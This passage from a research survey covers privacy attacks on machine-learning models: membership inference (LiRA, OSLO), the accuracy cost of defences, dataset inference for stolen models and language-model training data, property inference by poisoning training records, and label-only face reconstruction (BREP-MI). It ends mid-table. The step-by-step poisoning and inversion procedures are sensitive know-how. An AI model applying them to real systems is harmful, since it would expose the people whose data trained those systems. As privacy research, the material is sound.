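All these accuracies are averages over many records, and *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that averages hide what matters for privacy. For example, an attack that is always right for 0.1% of people and guesses at random for the rest has an accuracy of 50.05%. An attack that is right 50.05% of the time for everyone has the same accuracy, but only the first can expose anyone.

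They showed this in practice by testing an attack on a CIFAR-10 network with 92% test accuracy. The attack guesses "member" when a record's loss is low, and it was right 60% of the time on average. Among the 1% of records with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as the most likely members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, its guess of "non-member" was always right.

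Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members the attack identifies) at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. The correctness baseline cannot be evaluated this way because its false-positive rate equals the model's test accuracy, and it has no threshold that the attacker could raise to reduce that rate.

The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) compares a record's score only with other scores for the same record, because some records are so easy that any good model gives them a high score, whether or not it was trained on them.

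1. Train many shadow models, half of them with the record in the training set and half without.
2. Note the score *p* that each shadow model gives the record's true class, and convert it to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because the converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the values from models trained with the record and another to the rest.
4. Query the target model, convert its score in the same way, and divide the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second. A high ratio points to membership.

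Suppose the target gives a record a score of 0.996, which converts to about 5.5. If the converted scores average 6 with the record in training and 3 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1, the likelihood ratio is about 20, which is strong evidence of membership. For a record whose averages are 6 and 5.8, the same score gives a ratio of 0.92, which is no evidence of membership. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test has a higher true-positive rate than a likelihood-ratio test at the same false-positive rate, but LiRA computes the ratio only from estimated distributions of a single number.

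With 256 shadow models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100. The low-loss attack identified 0.0% on both, although its average accuracy was only 4 to 5 percentage points lower. Training a shadow model took six minutes, so training 256 takes about 26 hours on one machine. The attacker can reuse the models for many records. The attacker can also train them before knowing which records to test, by using only models trained without the tested record, which lowers the true-positive rate by at most a fifth.

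LiRA is still the standard of comparison. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) calls it the state of the art when the attacker has enough shadow models. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) tries to use less computation by comparing the record being tested with many others. Its membership score is the share of those comparisons in which the model's output favours the record by a large enough margin. Both attacks need the model's scores, and Carlini and colleagues left open whether label-only attacks could succeed at low false-positive rates.

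### Label-only attacks with few false accusations

The older label-only attacks mostly fail this test. In *OSLO*, Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024) ran them against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, and the best identified 0.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Measuring boundary distance more precisely does not help much, because some non-members also lie far from the boundary. A single threshold for all records does not account for how hard each one is to classify, the same weakness Carlini and colleagues found in the low-loss attack.

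OSLO, short for "one-shot label-only", adjusts its test to each record and queries the target model only once per record. The attacker first trains surrogate models on their own data, some as source models and others as validation models. The attack then has three steps.

1. Use the gradients of the source models to change the record in small steps towards a wrong label.
2. Stop when the validation models' score for the correct class falls below a threshold *τ*. None of these models was trained on the record, so the change should now be just large enough to fool a model that has never seen it.
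3. Send the changed record to the target. If the target still returns the correct label, guess "member".

A lower *τ* means a larger change, so fewer non-members keep their label and the false-positive rate falls. On the CIFAR-100 network, OSLO identified 6.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 18.9% at 1%. The best older attack identified 2.7% at the 1% rate. OSLO needs the validation models to keep false positives low. When Peng and colleagues left them out on CIFAR-10 and allowed every image the same change of 8/255, the attack identified 20.1% of members but also wrongly identified 13% of non-members as members.

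The figures at a 0.1% false positive rate are rough because each test used only 1,000 non-members, so that rate means one false positive. The figures at a 1% rate are based on ten false positives and are somewhat more reliable.

OSLO reduces the number of queries an attacker needs, but not the amount of data. The attacker must have data from the same distribution as the target's training set, though they don't need to know the target's architecture or training algorithm. In the CIFAR tests, the attacker had 25,000 such images, as many as the target was trained on. Someone attacking a hospital's model would need a comparable collection of patient records. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that synthetic data could ease it.

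Yutong Wu and colleagues' YOQO ("you only query once"), another attack from 2024, also reduces the number of queries. Peng and colleagues, who have a rival attack, say that YOQO cannot be adjusted to make fewer false accusations by missing more members, and that it does not work at low false-positive rates. They left it out of their experiments for that reason, so they did not test these claims.

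*Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (Dai and Lu, 2025) extends label-only attacks to models that classify whole graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms joined by bonds. The attacker adds small random amounts to the non-zero features of a graph's nodes and counts how often the label stays correct. The attacker knows the target's architecture and training algorithm, has data from the same domain, and uses these to train a shadow model for choosing the size of the changes and the threshold for the count. The attack reached up to 82.5% accuracy, which is again an average.

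### What defences cost

To stop label-only attacks, an operator has to change how the model learns. Regularisation discourages overfitting, for example by adding a penalty for large weights to the training loss. L2 regularisation penalises the sum of the squared weights, and L1 the sum of their absolute values. Dropout, another form of regularisation, randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

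Reducing overfitting does not always protect against membership inference. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on shifted copies of 2,500 images, which raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7%. Attacks using scores or boundary distance became less accurate, but the attack using shifted copies became more accurate because the network had also learned to recognise the copies. This was close to a worst case for the defender, since training included every shift and the attacker knew how large the shifts were.

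Adversarial regularisation trains the model against a score-based attack, so that the model learns both to give accurate labels and to make the attack fail. In one test, it brought a score-based attack to within 3 percentage points of chance. Label-only attacks still did much better, because the gap between training and test accuracy had barely narrowed.

Differential privacy is the only one of these defences with a formal guarantee. A randomised training method is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible models,

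P(training on *D* gives a model in *S*) ≤ *e*^*ε* · P(training on *D*′ gives a model in *S*) + *δ*.

Adding or removing one person's record can therefore change the probability of any outcome only slightly if *ε* and *δ* are small. Let *S* be the models for which an attacker would guess that the record is a member. The inequality then says that

true-positive rate ≤ *e*^*ε* × false-positive rate + *δ*.

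If a model is trained with differential privacy at *ε* = 1 and a negligible *δ*, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.27% of members, which is *e*^*ε* times the false-positive rate. This limit holds for any number of queries and whether the model returns labels or scores, because the guarantee covers the model itself. At *ε* = 100, *e*^*ε* has 44 digits, so the guarantee gives no useful limit.

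The usual method, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient for each training record, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, and adds random noise before updating the weights. This limits each record's influence on the model, but the noise and the shortened gradients also slow learning. When Choquette-Choo and colleagues tuned DP-SGD to match the test accuracy of undefended models, *ε* rose above 100.

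Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that only differential privacy and strong L2 regularisation consistently reduced membership leakage, including for unusual records, which are the easiest to identify, but both lowered test accuracy considerably. Li and Zhang also found that strong differential privacy, L1 and L2 regularisation reduced leakage but significantly lowered accuracy. The best compromise Choquette-Choo and colleagues found was to train a network on non-private data first and then adapt it to the private data with DP-SGD, which caused little loss of accuracy but requires suitable public data.

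*AdaMixup* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several defences on the same data. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, with *ε* = 1 for differential privacy. AdaMixup, their own method, trains on blends of two images and changes the proportions during training.

| Defence | Model's test accuracy | Accuracy of the label-only attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.95% | 78.43% |
| MemGuard | 60.95% | 81.94% |
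| Dropout | 60.92% | 54.41% |
| L1 regularisation | 60.28% | 54.79% |
| L2 regularisation | 61.23% | 54.23% |
| DP-SGD | 56.21% | 50.21% |
| AdaMixup | 61.21% | 50.04% |

Differential privacy lowered the model's accuracy by about 5 percentage points and reduced the attack to chance. But the undefended model was right only 61% of the time, whereas the CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and colleagues attacked reached 92%, so the table does not show how much accuracy a good model would lose with these defences. The MemGuard figure is also odd. MemGuard does not change any labels, so the attack should do exactly as well as with no defence, as it did on the other three datasets. The attack results are average accuracies, so an attack accuracy of 50% does not rule out that someone could identify a few members with confidence.

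OSLO is a harder test of defences because it works at low false-positive rates. Peng and colleagues ran it against six defences on CIFAR-10. MemGuard had no effect, and the defences that reduce memorisation worked only at strengths that lowered test accuracy. Adversarial training, which they tested separately, weakened the attack but was not a sufficient defence on its own.

### Whether the threat justifies the cost

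In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue that these attacks often don't threaten privacy. They propose five conditions that must all hold before an attack on a classifier is a real threat.

- The training data could reveal something sensitive about an identifiable person.
- The model is not overfitted, with a test accuracy at most 10 percentage points below its training accuracy.
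- The model is good enough to deploy, with a test accuracy within 5% of the best known.
- At least 95% of the people whom the attack names as members really are members, even if only 10% of the candidates are.
- The attack is affordable. They class any attack that trains two or more extra models as high-cost.

They conclude that existing attacks do not meet these conditions on realistic data and models, and that developers who rely on these attacks to measure risk may give up accuracy for protection they do not need.

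The condition about naming members correctly is a serious problem for label-only attacks. If a share *p* of the candidates are members, the share of accusations that are correct is

*p* · TPR / (*p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. For OSLO's result on CIFAR-100 (6.7% and 0.1%), this gives 99% if half the candidates are members, 88% if a tenth are, and 40% if one in a hundred is. The correctness baseline with 100% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy would be right about only 12% of the people it accuses if a tenth are members.

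LiRA does better, identifying 2.2% of members on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. If a tenth of the candidates were members, more than 99% of its positive predictions would be correct. The figure is uncertain because that false-positive rate corresponds to only two or three false positives in ten runs with 25,000 non-members each. Jebreel and colleagues also cite a study in which LiRA's success collapsed when the model was trained to avoid overfitting, the attacker set thresholds from shadow models, and few candidates were members.

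The proportion of candidates that are members depends on what the attacker already knows. Choquette-Choo and colleagues give the example of an attacker who knows that someone took part in one of two medical studies, each of which produced a model, but not which one. That attacker starts with even odds. The compute condition is also debatable. Many attackers could spend 26 hours training 256 small networks, but not many could train even a few copies of a very large model.

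Jebreel and colleagues' most general argument is that membership is either deniable or no secret. If the training data cover only part of a population, someone else may share the attributes that the attacker knows, so a person can plausibly deny that a record is theirs. If the data cover everyone, the attacker already knows that the person is included. The argument is strong when the attacker knows only someone's age, sex and postcode, but much weaker when the attacker has the person's own brain scan or photograph, which nobody else shares. Jebreel and colleagues accept that membership can itself be sensitive, and Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack on sensitive data succeeds if it reliably exposes even a few people.

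## Dataset inference: testing whether a model was trained on a given dataset

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) introduced the technique as a way to detect stolen models. A company that trained a model on private data may suspect that a rival copied the data, copied the model, or sent the model many queries and trained on the answers. Maini and colleagues argue that in each case the rival's model retains some information about the company's training records. The company has those records, so it can test whether the rival's model responds to them differently than to similar records that were not used in training.

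### How weak signals add up

Maini and colleagues first work this out for a linear classifier. Each record has a label *y* of +1 or −1, some features that determine the label, and *D* further features that are noise with variance *σ*². Training starts with all weights at zero and adds each record to them once, multiplied by its label. The weights on the noise features therefore equal the sum of the noise in all *m* training records, each multiplied by its label.

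A record's margin is *y* times the classifier's output and is proportional to the record's distance from the decision boundary. The classifier multiplies the record's noise by a sum that contains the training records' noise. For a training record, that sum includes its own noise, and the product of the noise with itself averages *Dσ*². The products with other records' noise average zero. A new record has only those products, so the margins of training records are larger by *Dσ*² on average.

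For a single record, this difference is tiny compared with the random variation. In Maini and colleagues' example, *D* is 900 and *m* is 50,000, so the difference is 900*σ*², while the margins of individual records have a standard deviation of about 6,700*σ*². The best cut-off would classify only 52.7% of records correctly as members or non-members. The difference between the average margin of all 50,000 training records and that of 50,000 new ones has a standard deviation of only about 42*σ*², which reduces the chance of a wrong decision to about 10⁻²⁶. The size of the training set cancels out, because a larger set makes each record harder to detect but gives the owner more records to average.

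Such a comparison usually produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Suppose it takes noise of size 1.03 on average to change a model's label for a private image and 1.00 for a public one, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. The best cut-off classifies a single image correctly as private or public 56% of the time. The difference between the average for *k* private images and the average for *k* public ones has a standard deviation of 0.10·√(2/*k*).

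- With 50 images in each group, this is 0.02. The difference of 0.03 is 1.5 standard deviations, and the p-value is 0.07.
- With 200 images, it is 0.01. The difference is 3 standard deviations, and the p-value is 0.001.
- With 500 images, it is 0.0063. The difference is 4.7 standard deviations, and the p-value is about one in a million.

A small p-value rules out only chance. If the private images happen to be sharper than the public ones, the p-value can shrink just as fast for a model that was not trained on the private images.

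### The Blind Walk

An owner who sees only the suspect model's labels cannot compute margins directly, so Maini and colleagues estimate them with a method they call the Blind Walk.

1. Start at a record, choose a random direction, and take equal steps until the label changes or 50 steps have passed. Note the distance.
2. Repeat this 30 times, drawing ten directions from each of three noise distributions. The record now has a list of 30 distances.
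3. Do this on the owner's own model for private training records and for public records of the same kind. Train a small neural network to turn each list into a score that is low for private records and high for public ones.
4. Collect the same distances from the suspect model, for equal numbers of private and public records, and let the small network score them.
5. Use a one-sided t-test to check whether the private records score lower on average than the public ones by more than chance would explain. If the p-value is below a limit chosen in advance, such as 1%, call the model stolen. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

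The Blind Walk measures how far the boundary lies in typical directions, whereas HopSkipJump searches for the nearest point on it. Maini and colleagues also tried a white-box version that uses gradients to find the nearest boundary, and it mostly did worse than the Blind Walk. They suggest that even training images have adversarial examples close by, so the shortest distance reveals less about how stable a label is than the average distance.

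Testing 100 records takes fewer than 30,000 queries, or about $3 at the price that Choquette-Choo and colleagues cite. Each query also reveals a private record to the suspect, which matters more to the owner than the price. Testing a new record gives more information than measuring more distances for one already tested. Ten distances per record were enough for most types of theft.

### Which thefts the test detected

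Maini and colleagues tried six ways of stealing a model. The table gives their Blind Walk results with ten private records. The effect size is the average score of the public records minus that of the private ones. The first row is for an exact copy of the owner's model, and the last is for a model that was not stolen, included for comparison.

| How the suspect model was made | CIFAR-10: effect size | p-value | CIFAR-100: effect size | p-value |
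|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.82 | 10⁻⁴² | 1.97 | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Stole the data, trained a different architecture | 1.40 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.47 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Stole the data, trained a model to match the owner's scores | 0.78 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.10 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Stole the model, trained it further on other images | 1.84 | 10⁻²⁷ | 1.42 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Stole the model, trained a new one using only synthetic images | 0.41 | 10⁻² | 0.41 | 10⁻² |
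| Queried the model for scores | 1.05 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.18 | 10⁻¹ |
| Queried the model for labels | 1.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.11 | 10⁻¹ |
| Innocent model | −0.40 | 0.68 | −1.79 | 1 |

Ten records were enough for a p-value of about 1% or less except when the thief had only queried the CIFAR-100 model. For most thefts, the test reached the 1% level before the owner had revealed 50 records.

The smallest p-values look more impressive than they should. Maini and colleagues repeated each test 100 times with different records and combined the p-values by their harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest ones. If one repetition gave 10⁻¹⁰ and the other 99 gave 0.1, the harmonic mean would be about 10⁻⁸. The effect sizes better show how clearly the test separates the two groups.

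The test also worked when a thief mixed stolen data with their own. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, adding 30% of the owner's training set to other data gave a p-value of 0.008 with ten records, compared with 0.31 when no data was stolen. On ImageNet, Maini and colleagues treated one published network as the owner's and correctly detected that two others, AlexNet and Inception V3, had been trained on the same images. The method therefore doesn't need the badly overfitted models that many membership inference studies used.

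### Innocent models and thieves who escape

The innocent model in the table was an easy case because, as Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Maini and colleagues trained it on the same public records that they compared with the private ones. Such a model tends to have larger margins on the public records, the opposite of what theft would produce. This probably explains the negative effect sizes. A real competitor's model would not have this protection against a false accusation.

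Szyller and colleagues therefore split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at random into two halves. They trained the owner's model on one half and an innocent company's model on the other, and used the test images as the public records. They did the same with CIFAR-100. The table gives averages over five runs with ten private records.

| Model | CIFAR-10: effect size | p-value | CIFAR-100: effect size | p-value |
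|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's model | 1.62 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.80 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Innocent model, trained on the other half | 1.14 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.32 | 10⁻² |
| Innocent model, trained on the public records | −0.29 | 0.46 | −0.37 | 0.67 |

The test gave a false positive for a model trained on none of the owner's data, and revealing more records, up to 100, strengthened that false result. Szyller and colleagues tried to fix the scoring network by adding some of the innocent company's data to the public records used to train it, and then by making the network larger, but the CIFAR-10 p-value stayed at 10⁻⁷ or below.

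They also examined the theory. Maini and colleagues' near-certain result for linear classifiers averages over the whole training set, whereas an owner wants to reveal only a few records. If the owner reveals *k* of them and uses the cut-off that balances both kinds of error, Szyller and colleagues put the probability of accusing an innocent model at

1 − Φ(√(*kD*) / (2√(2*m*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations. For Maini and colleagues' own example, with *D* = 900 and *m* = 50,000, revealing ten records gives 44%. Szyller and colleagues argue that a linear model with so many noise features may also be a poor classifier. With only ten noise features, the probability is still 31% after the owner reveals 10,000 records. A stricter cut-off would protect innocent models but miss most thefts. Deep networks can memorise more than this linear model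 does, so the formula does not predict how the test performs on them.

For deep networks, Szyller and colleagues prove a bound on how much the average margins of two models can differ when they are trained on separate samples from the same distribution. They take this as the reason for the false accusations, but it explains them only partly, at best. Similar margins would make the innocent model hard to tell from the owner's, but they would not explain why it responds so differently to the private and public images when it was trained on neither. If the two groups were alike, a sound test at the 1% level would lead to a false accusation only about once in 100 tries. Either the images differ in some way unrelated to training, or the procedure itself introduces a difference. The experiments don't settle which, and an owner in a real dispute would also have trouble telling.

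Similar data are a problem for single-record tests too. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that these tests often classify a non-member as a member when it closely resembles a true member. If an auditor used such a test in court, the accused company could discredit it by showing how often it fails on similar records. Two companies may well have similar data without any theft, for example because both work in the same narrow field or bought synthetic data from the same vendor.

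A thief can also escape the test through adversarial training, which makes labels more stable under small changes. Szyller and colleagues tested a thief who stole the whole dataset and used the same architecture as the owner, but trained on adversarial examples. The p-value rose from about 10⁻²¹ to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and from about 10⁻³¹ to 0.43 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100. Letting the Blind Walk take up to 200 steps instead of 50 did not help the owner.

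### Dataset inference for language models

The closest thing to a reply is *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024), in which two of the original researchers extend the idea to large language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The method requires the suspected texts and the comparison texts to come from the same distribution, and it checks for false accusations by comparing two sets of texts that the model never saw. The test needs the model's loss, which measures how improbable a text is under the model, so it does not work with label-only access. Maini, Jia and colleagues propose that a court or other trusted arbiter could obtain access to the loss.

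Maini and colleagues first showed that an earlier membership test, Min-K% Prob, mostly detected when a text was written. The test uses the least probable tokens in a text, and had reached an AUC of about 0.7 in distinguishing pre-2023 Wikipedia articles from later ones. When Maini and colleagues compared training and held-out articles from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5, which is chance. When they compared held-out pre-2023 articles with the later ones, the AUC was 0.7 again, even though the model had been trained on neither group.

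No single membership test worked on every type of text, so Maini and colleagues combined 52 of them. They split both the suspected and the comparison texts in two. On one half, they used a linear regression to learn which test scores help separate the two groups. On the other half, they used a t-test to compare the groups' combined scores. They tested Pythia models, which were trained on a public collection of texts called the Pile. With 1,000 texts, the p-value was below 0.1 for each of the 20 parts of the Pile they tested, and often below 10⁻³⁰. When they compared two sets of unseen texts, it was above 0.1 every time.

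Twenty tests without a false alarm are weak evidence on their own, since they are compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 14%. But Maini and colleagues combined the results of ten random splits cautiously. Ten p-values of 0.05, for example, combine to 0.40. A greater difficulty is finding comparison texts that the model has never seen but that resemble the suspected ones in every other way. Maini and colleagues suggest that an author could use unpublished drafts.

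In *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the need for the loss. The owner fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the dataset, which means training it a little further, and compares its answers before and after. They found that the answers change more if the model was originally trained on that dataset. On GPT-3.5, the p-value was 0.00006 for books in the training data and 0.71 for other books, and the test cost about $156. The method requires both a service that offers fine-tuning and texts that the model has certainly not seen. Researchers have also applied dataset inference to the running times of object detectors.

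### Can such a test prove anything?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that tests of this type cannot convincingly show that a large commercial model was trained on a given dataset. An accuser has to show that the model would probably have behaved differently without the disputed data. To measure the test's false-positive rate directly, the accuser would have to train many copies of the model without that data, but outsiders don't know the rest of the training set or the exact training method, and could not afford the training.

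Testing the one available model on other records cannot reliably establish the false-positive rate for a disputed article. Suppose that half of all models trained without the article would still have a low loss on it by chance, while no model has a low loss on any of the comparison articles. A test that treats a low loss as proof of training would produce no false alarms on the comparison articles, but its false-positive rate for the disputed article would be 50%.

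Articles written after the model's training are flawed comparison records because they differ from earlier articles in topic and style, as the Wikipedia example showed. Articles from just before and just after the training cut-off are more alike, but they are useful only for disputes about that short period. Developers' stated cut-off dates may also be wrong. Even if the date is right, a developer may have collected a given website long before it, in which case the test would examine articles that were never in the training set.

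Zhang and colleagues also object to the unpublished drafts that Maini and colleagues suggested for comparison. A final version usually differs in quality from a draft, and publishing it changes what other people write. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen the name Harry Potter at random over an equally likely alternative, Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because so many Wikipedia pages mention Harry Potter. Someone comparing the published text with the alternative would wrongly take this as evidence that the developer had trained the model on the novels.

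### Designs that avoid the problem

The solution that Zhang and colleagues propose is to make a random choice before publication. The owner draws one item *x* from a set *X* of equally likely alternatives, publishes it, and later ranks all the alternatives by how familiar they are to the model. If the owner accuses the developer only when *x* is among the top *k*, then

false-positive rate ≤ *k*/|*X*|,

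where |*X*| is the number of alternatives. The proof is short. If the model does not depend on which item the owner drew, then for any fixed model at most *k* items can be in the top *k*, and the draw lands on one of them with a probability of at most *k*/|*X*|. The owner doesn't need to know anything about how the developer trained the model. With 1,000 alternatives, accusing only when the published item is in the top ten keeps the rate at or below 1%.

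The published item can be a canary, a random string hidden in the code of a web page. Readers won't see or quote it, so it should reach the model only if the developer collected the page. But the owner must plant it in advance, and a developer who removes hidden text from pages would remove the canary too.

Watermarking can also be used to test whether a model was trained on a given text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the owner's text slightly favours the green ones. A model trained on the text reproduces some of this bias, which the owner can test for. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which such a test succeeded when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark.

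For text already published without a canary or watermark, the best evidence is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word. If the accuser tries 1,000 prompts and each has a billion equally plausible continuations, a model that wasn't trained on the text has about a one in a million chance of reproducing even one of the original continuations. Nobody can count the plausible continuations exactly, but for a long and unusual passage the number is clearly enormous. A predictable continuation, such as "5 6 7 8" after "1 2 3 4", is not evidence that the model was trained on the text.

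The random-choice design would still work on a classifier that returns only labels, even though such a classifier cannot reproduce a passage, because the bound holds for any ranking, including one by Blind Walk distances. An owner could make two equally good versions of each of 100 photographs and toss a coin to decide which to publish. If the published version had the larger distance in 65 or more pairs, the p-value would be about 0.002 or less. The two versions would have to differ enough that training on one affected the model's response to it more than to the other.

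Random choice would also help the company in the original scenario, whose data were never public. Before training, it could set aside a random part of its records and keep them secret, then compare its training records with these instead of with public ones. A model that was not trained on the company's data should show no systematic difference between the two groups. The company would lose some training data, but it would not have to assume that public records resemble its own.

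More recent research tries to relax these requirements. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026), as its title indicates, aims to do without comparison records. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for developers to test how much their own model has memorised without changing the training data. The developer mixes the true labels of training records with labels generated by another model, such as an earlier version of the same one, and checks whether an attacker can use the trained model to tell which are real. This works only if the generated labels are convincing, since an attacker who could spot them without the trained model would make the leak look larger than it is. Generating a plausible label is much easier than generating a plausible new record, so the method does not yet solve the problem for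 the owner of a disputed dataset.

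## Recovering group proportions and faces from labels

Membership inference and dataset inference both start from records that the tester already has. An attacker who has none of the training records can still use a model's labels to learn what share of those records have some trait, or roughly what the people in a face-recognition system look like. Estimating the share works best when the attacker can add records to the training data, and recovering faces needs a large collection of public photographs.

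### How poisoned records reveal a proportion

Property inference means working out a statistic of the whole training set, such as the share of women in it. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) gives the example of several small companies that pool their emails to train a spam filter. One company could try to learn how many of the others' emails have a negative tone, which might show that those companies are doing badly.

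The attacker in this setting contributes a fraction *p* of the training records without seeing the rest, knows the training method, and can collect sample records with and without the trait. After training, they see only labels. They must decide between two possible shares, *t*₀ and *t*₁, so a random guess is right half the time.

To poison the data, the attacker takes records that have the trait and gives them all the same label, such as "high" in a model that predicts income. If few of the honest records have the trait, the poisoned records outweigh them and the model learns to link the trait with high income, but if many do, the honest records dominate.

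Suppose the model trains on 1,000 records, 100 of them poison, and that a group of similar people makes up a tenth of those with the trait. A third of the group have high incomes, so without poison a good model would predict "low" for them whatever share of the training data has the trait. The poison adds ten records from this group, all labelled "high".

- If 30% of the 900 honest records have the trait, 27 belong to the group and 9 of those are "high". With the poison, 19 of 37 are "high", or 51%.
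- If 70% have the trait, 63 belong to the group and 21 are "high". With the poison, 31 of 73 are "high", or 42%.

A good classifier predicts the more common label, so it returns "high" in the first case and "low" in the second. In general, if a record with the trait has label 1 with probability *q* in the honest data, and a share *t* of that data has the trait, poisoning changes the probability to

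(*p* + *t*(1 − *p*)*q*) / (*p* + *t*(1 − *p*)).

The label reveals the share when this value is above one half for *t*₀ and below it for *t*₁. With 10% poison and shares of 30% and 70%, this holds for records with *q* between 31% and 42%.

Chase and colleagues proved that the attack almost always succeeds if there are enough such records and the training method produces a nearly optimal classifier. Overfitting, which drives most membership inference, does not help this attack. A model that generalises well is more vulnerable because it follows the poisoned data more closely.

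In practice, the attacker does not know *q* and proceeds as follows.

1. Train many models on sample data, and keep the records on which they disagree, with 30% to 70% of the models predicting label 1.
2. Train shadow models on poisoned datasets, half with the share *t*₀ and half with *t*₁, and note the labels they give these records.
3. Train a linear model to tell from the labels which share a shadow model had, and apply it to the target's labels.

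The table gives the accuracy of this attack, using 1,000 queries, on income models trained on 1,000 US census records. The white-box attack, from earlier work, reads the parameters of a neural network and does not poison the training data.

| Trait | Shares to tell apart | White-box attack | Labels, no poison | Labels with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 40% or 60% women | 96% | 61% | 99% (3% poison) |
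| Race | 10% or 25% Black | 95% | 55% | 97% (5% poison) |
| Random yes/no feature | 5% or 15% "yes" | 52% | 50% | 100% (5% poison) |

For gender, 3% poison is only 30 records. The random feature is unrelated to income, and neither of the attacks without poison did much better than chance on it, so the poison creates this leak. Chase and colleagues also attacked spam filters trained on Enron emails. With 500 queries and about 10% poison, they could tell with over 90% accuracy whether 5% or 10% of the emails had a negative tone, although tone was not one of the filters' features.

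Poisoning seems less necessary for traits that the model's task already involves. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022) ran a poisoning-free attack with only labels instead of its usual confidence scores. In most cases, this made the attack only negligibly less effective.

Most of Chase and colleagues' targets were simple models with small training sets. On neural networks trained on 1,000 records, the attack's accuracy fell from 100% with one hidden layer to 81% with five. It rose to 92% when the five-layer network had 10,000 records and the attacker trained more shadow models. The attacker also only had to choose between two group proportions known in advance, which is much easier than estimating an unknown one.

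Too much poison weakens the attack. With 30% poison and shares of 30% and 70%, the formula implies that only records with *q* below 19% reveal the share, and step 1 leaves most of those out. This may be why accuracy in an Enron test with these shares began to drop at around 30% poison. *SNAP* (2022), a later poisoning attack, reached 90% accuracy on some traits with only 0.6% poison. But its label-only version did as well as its score-based version only in a narrow range of poisoning rates, which the attacker has to find.

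Differential privacy offers little protection because it hides the influence of single records, and moving from 40% to 60% women changes 200 records in 1,000. Someone who inspects the training data might notice the poison, and the poisoned models also predicted label 1 somewhat too often. *QuanText* (2026) reports that existing defences for classifiers mostly rely on adversarial training or on making the model unlearn the property, so the developer has to change the training procedure.

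### BREP-MI: moving away from the boundary

Model inversion reconstructs what the training data for a class look like. The usual target is a face-recognition model in which each class is one person. In 2015, Matt Fredrikson and colleagues recovered recognisable faces from confidence scores. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced BREP-MI, the first inversion attack that needs only labels.

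The attacker first trains an image generator on public photographs of other people. The generator turns a list of numbers, the latent vector *z*, into a face. The attacker then searches over latent vectors instead of pixels, which keeps the images face-like and leaves far fewer numbers to search.

HopSkipJump estimates directions at the boundary because that is where labels change. BREP-MI is based on the idea that the most typical face of a person lies inside that person's region, as far as possible from any boundary.

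1. Generate random faces until the model gives one of them the target person's label.
2. Query 32 random points on a sphere around its latent vector, with a radius of 2.
3. If some of them lose the label, average their directions and move the opposite way. If the new point itself loses the label, go back and draw new directions.
4. If all 32 keep the label, save the point and enlarge the radius by 30%.
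5. Stop after 1,000 rounds at the same radius without success, and return the last saved point.

The sphere has to grow because a small one near the middle of the region doesn't reach the boundary, so its labels reveal no direction.

For linear models, Kahla and colleagues proved that the expected direction approaches the true gradient as the radius grows. With curved boundaries, the estimate gets worse beyond some radius. In their measurements, which fit this pattern, 23% of the images saved at a radius of 2 passed as the target person, compared with 80% at 12.6 and 70% at 16.3. The search reached a radius of 12.6 for 71% of the people. The attacker cannot tell which radius is best because they have no photographs of the target to compare with.

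Researchers check an attack's image with a second classifier, which has a different architecture but was trained on the same private photographs. The attack succeeds if this classifier also recognises the target person. The table gives success rates for attacks on one network, FaceNet64, with 64-by-64-pixel images. GMI and KED-MI are white-box attacks, and LB-MI uses scores. In the first four columns of results, the public photographs come from the same collection as the private ones but show different people. In the last column, they come from FFHQ, a separate and varied collection of faces.

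| Private photographs | GMI | KED-MI | LB-MI | BREP-MI | BREP-MI with FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
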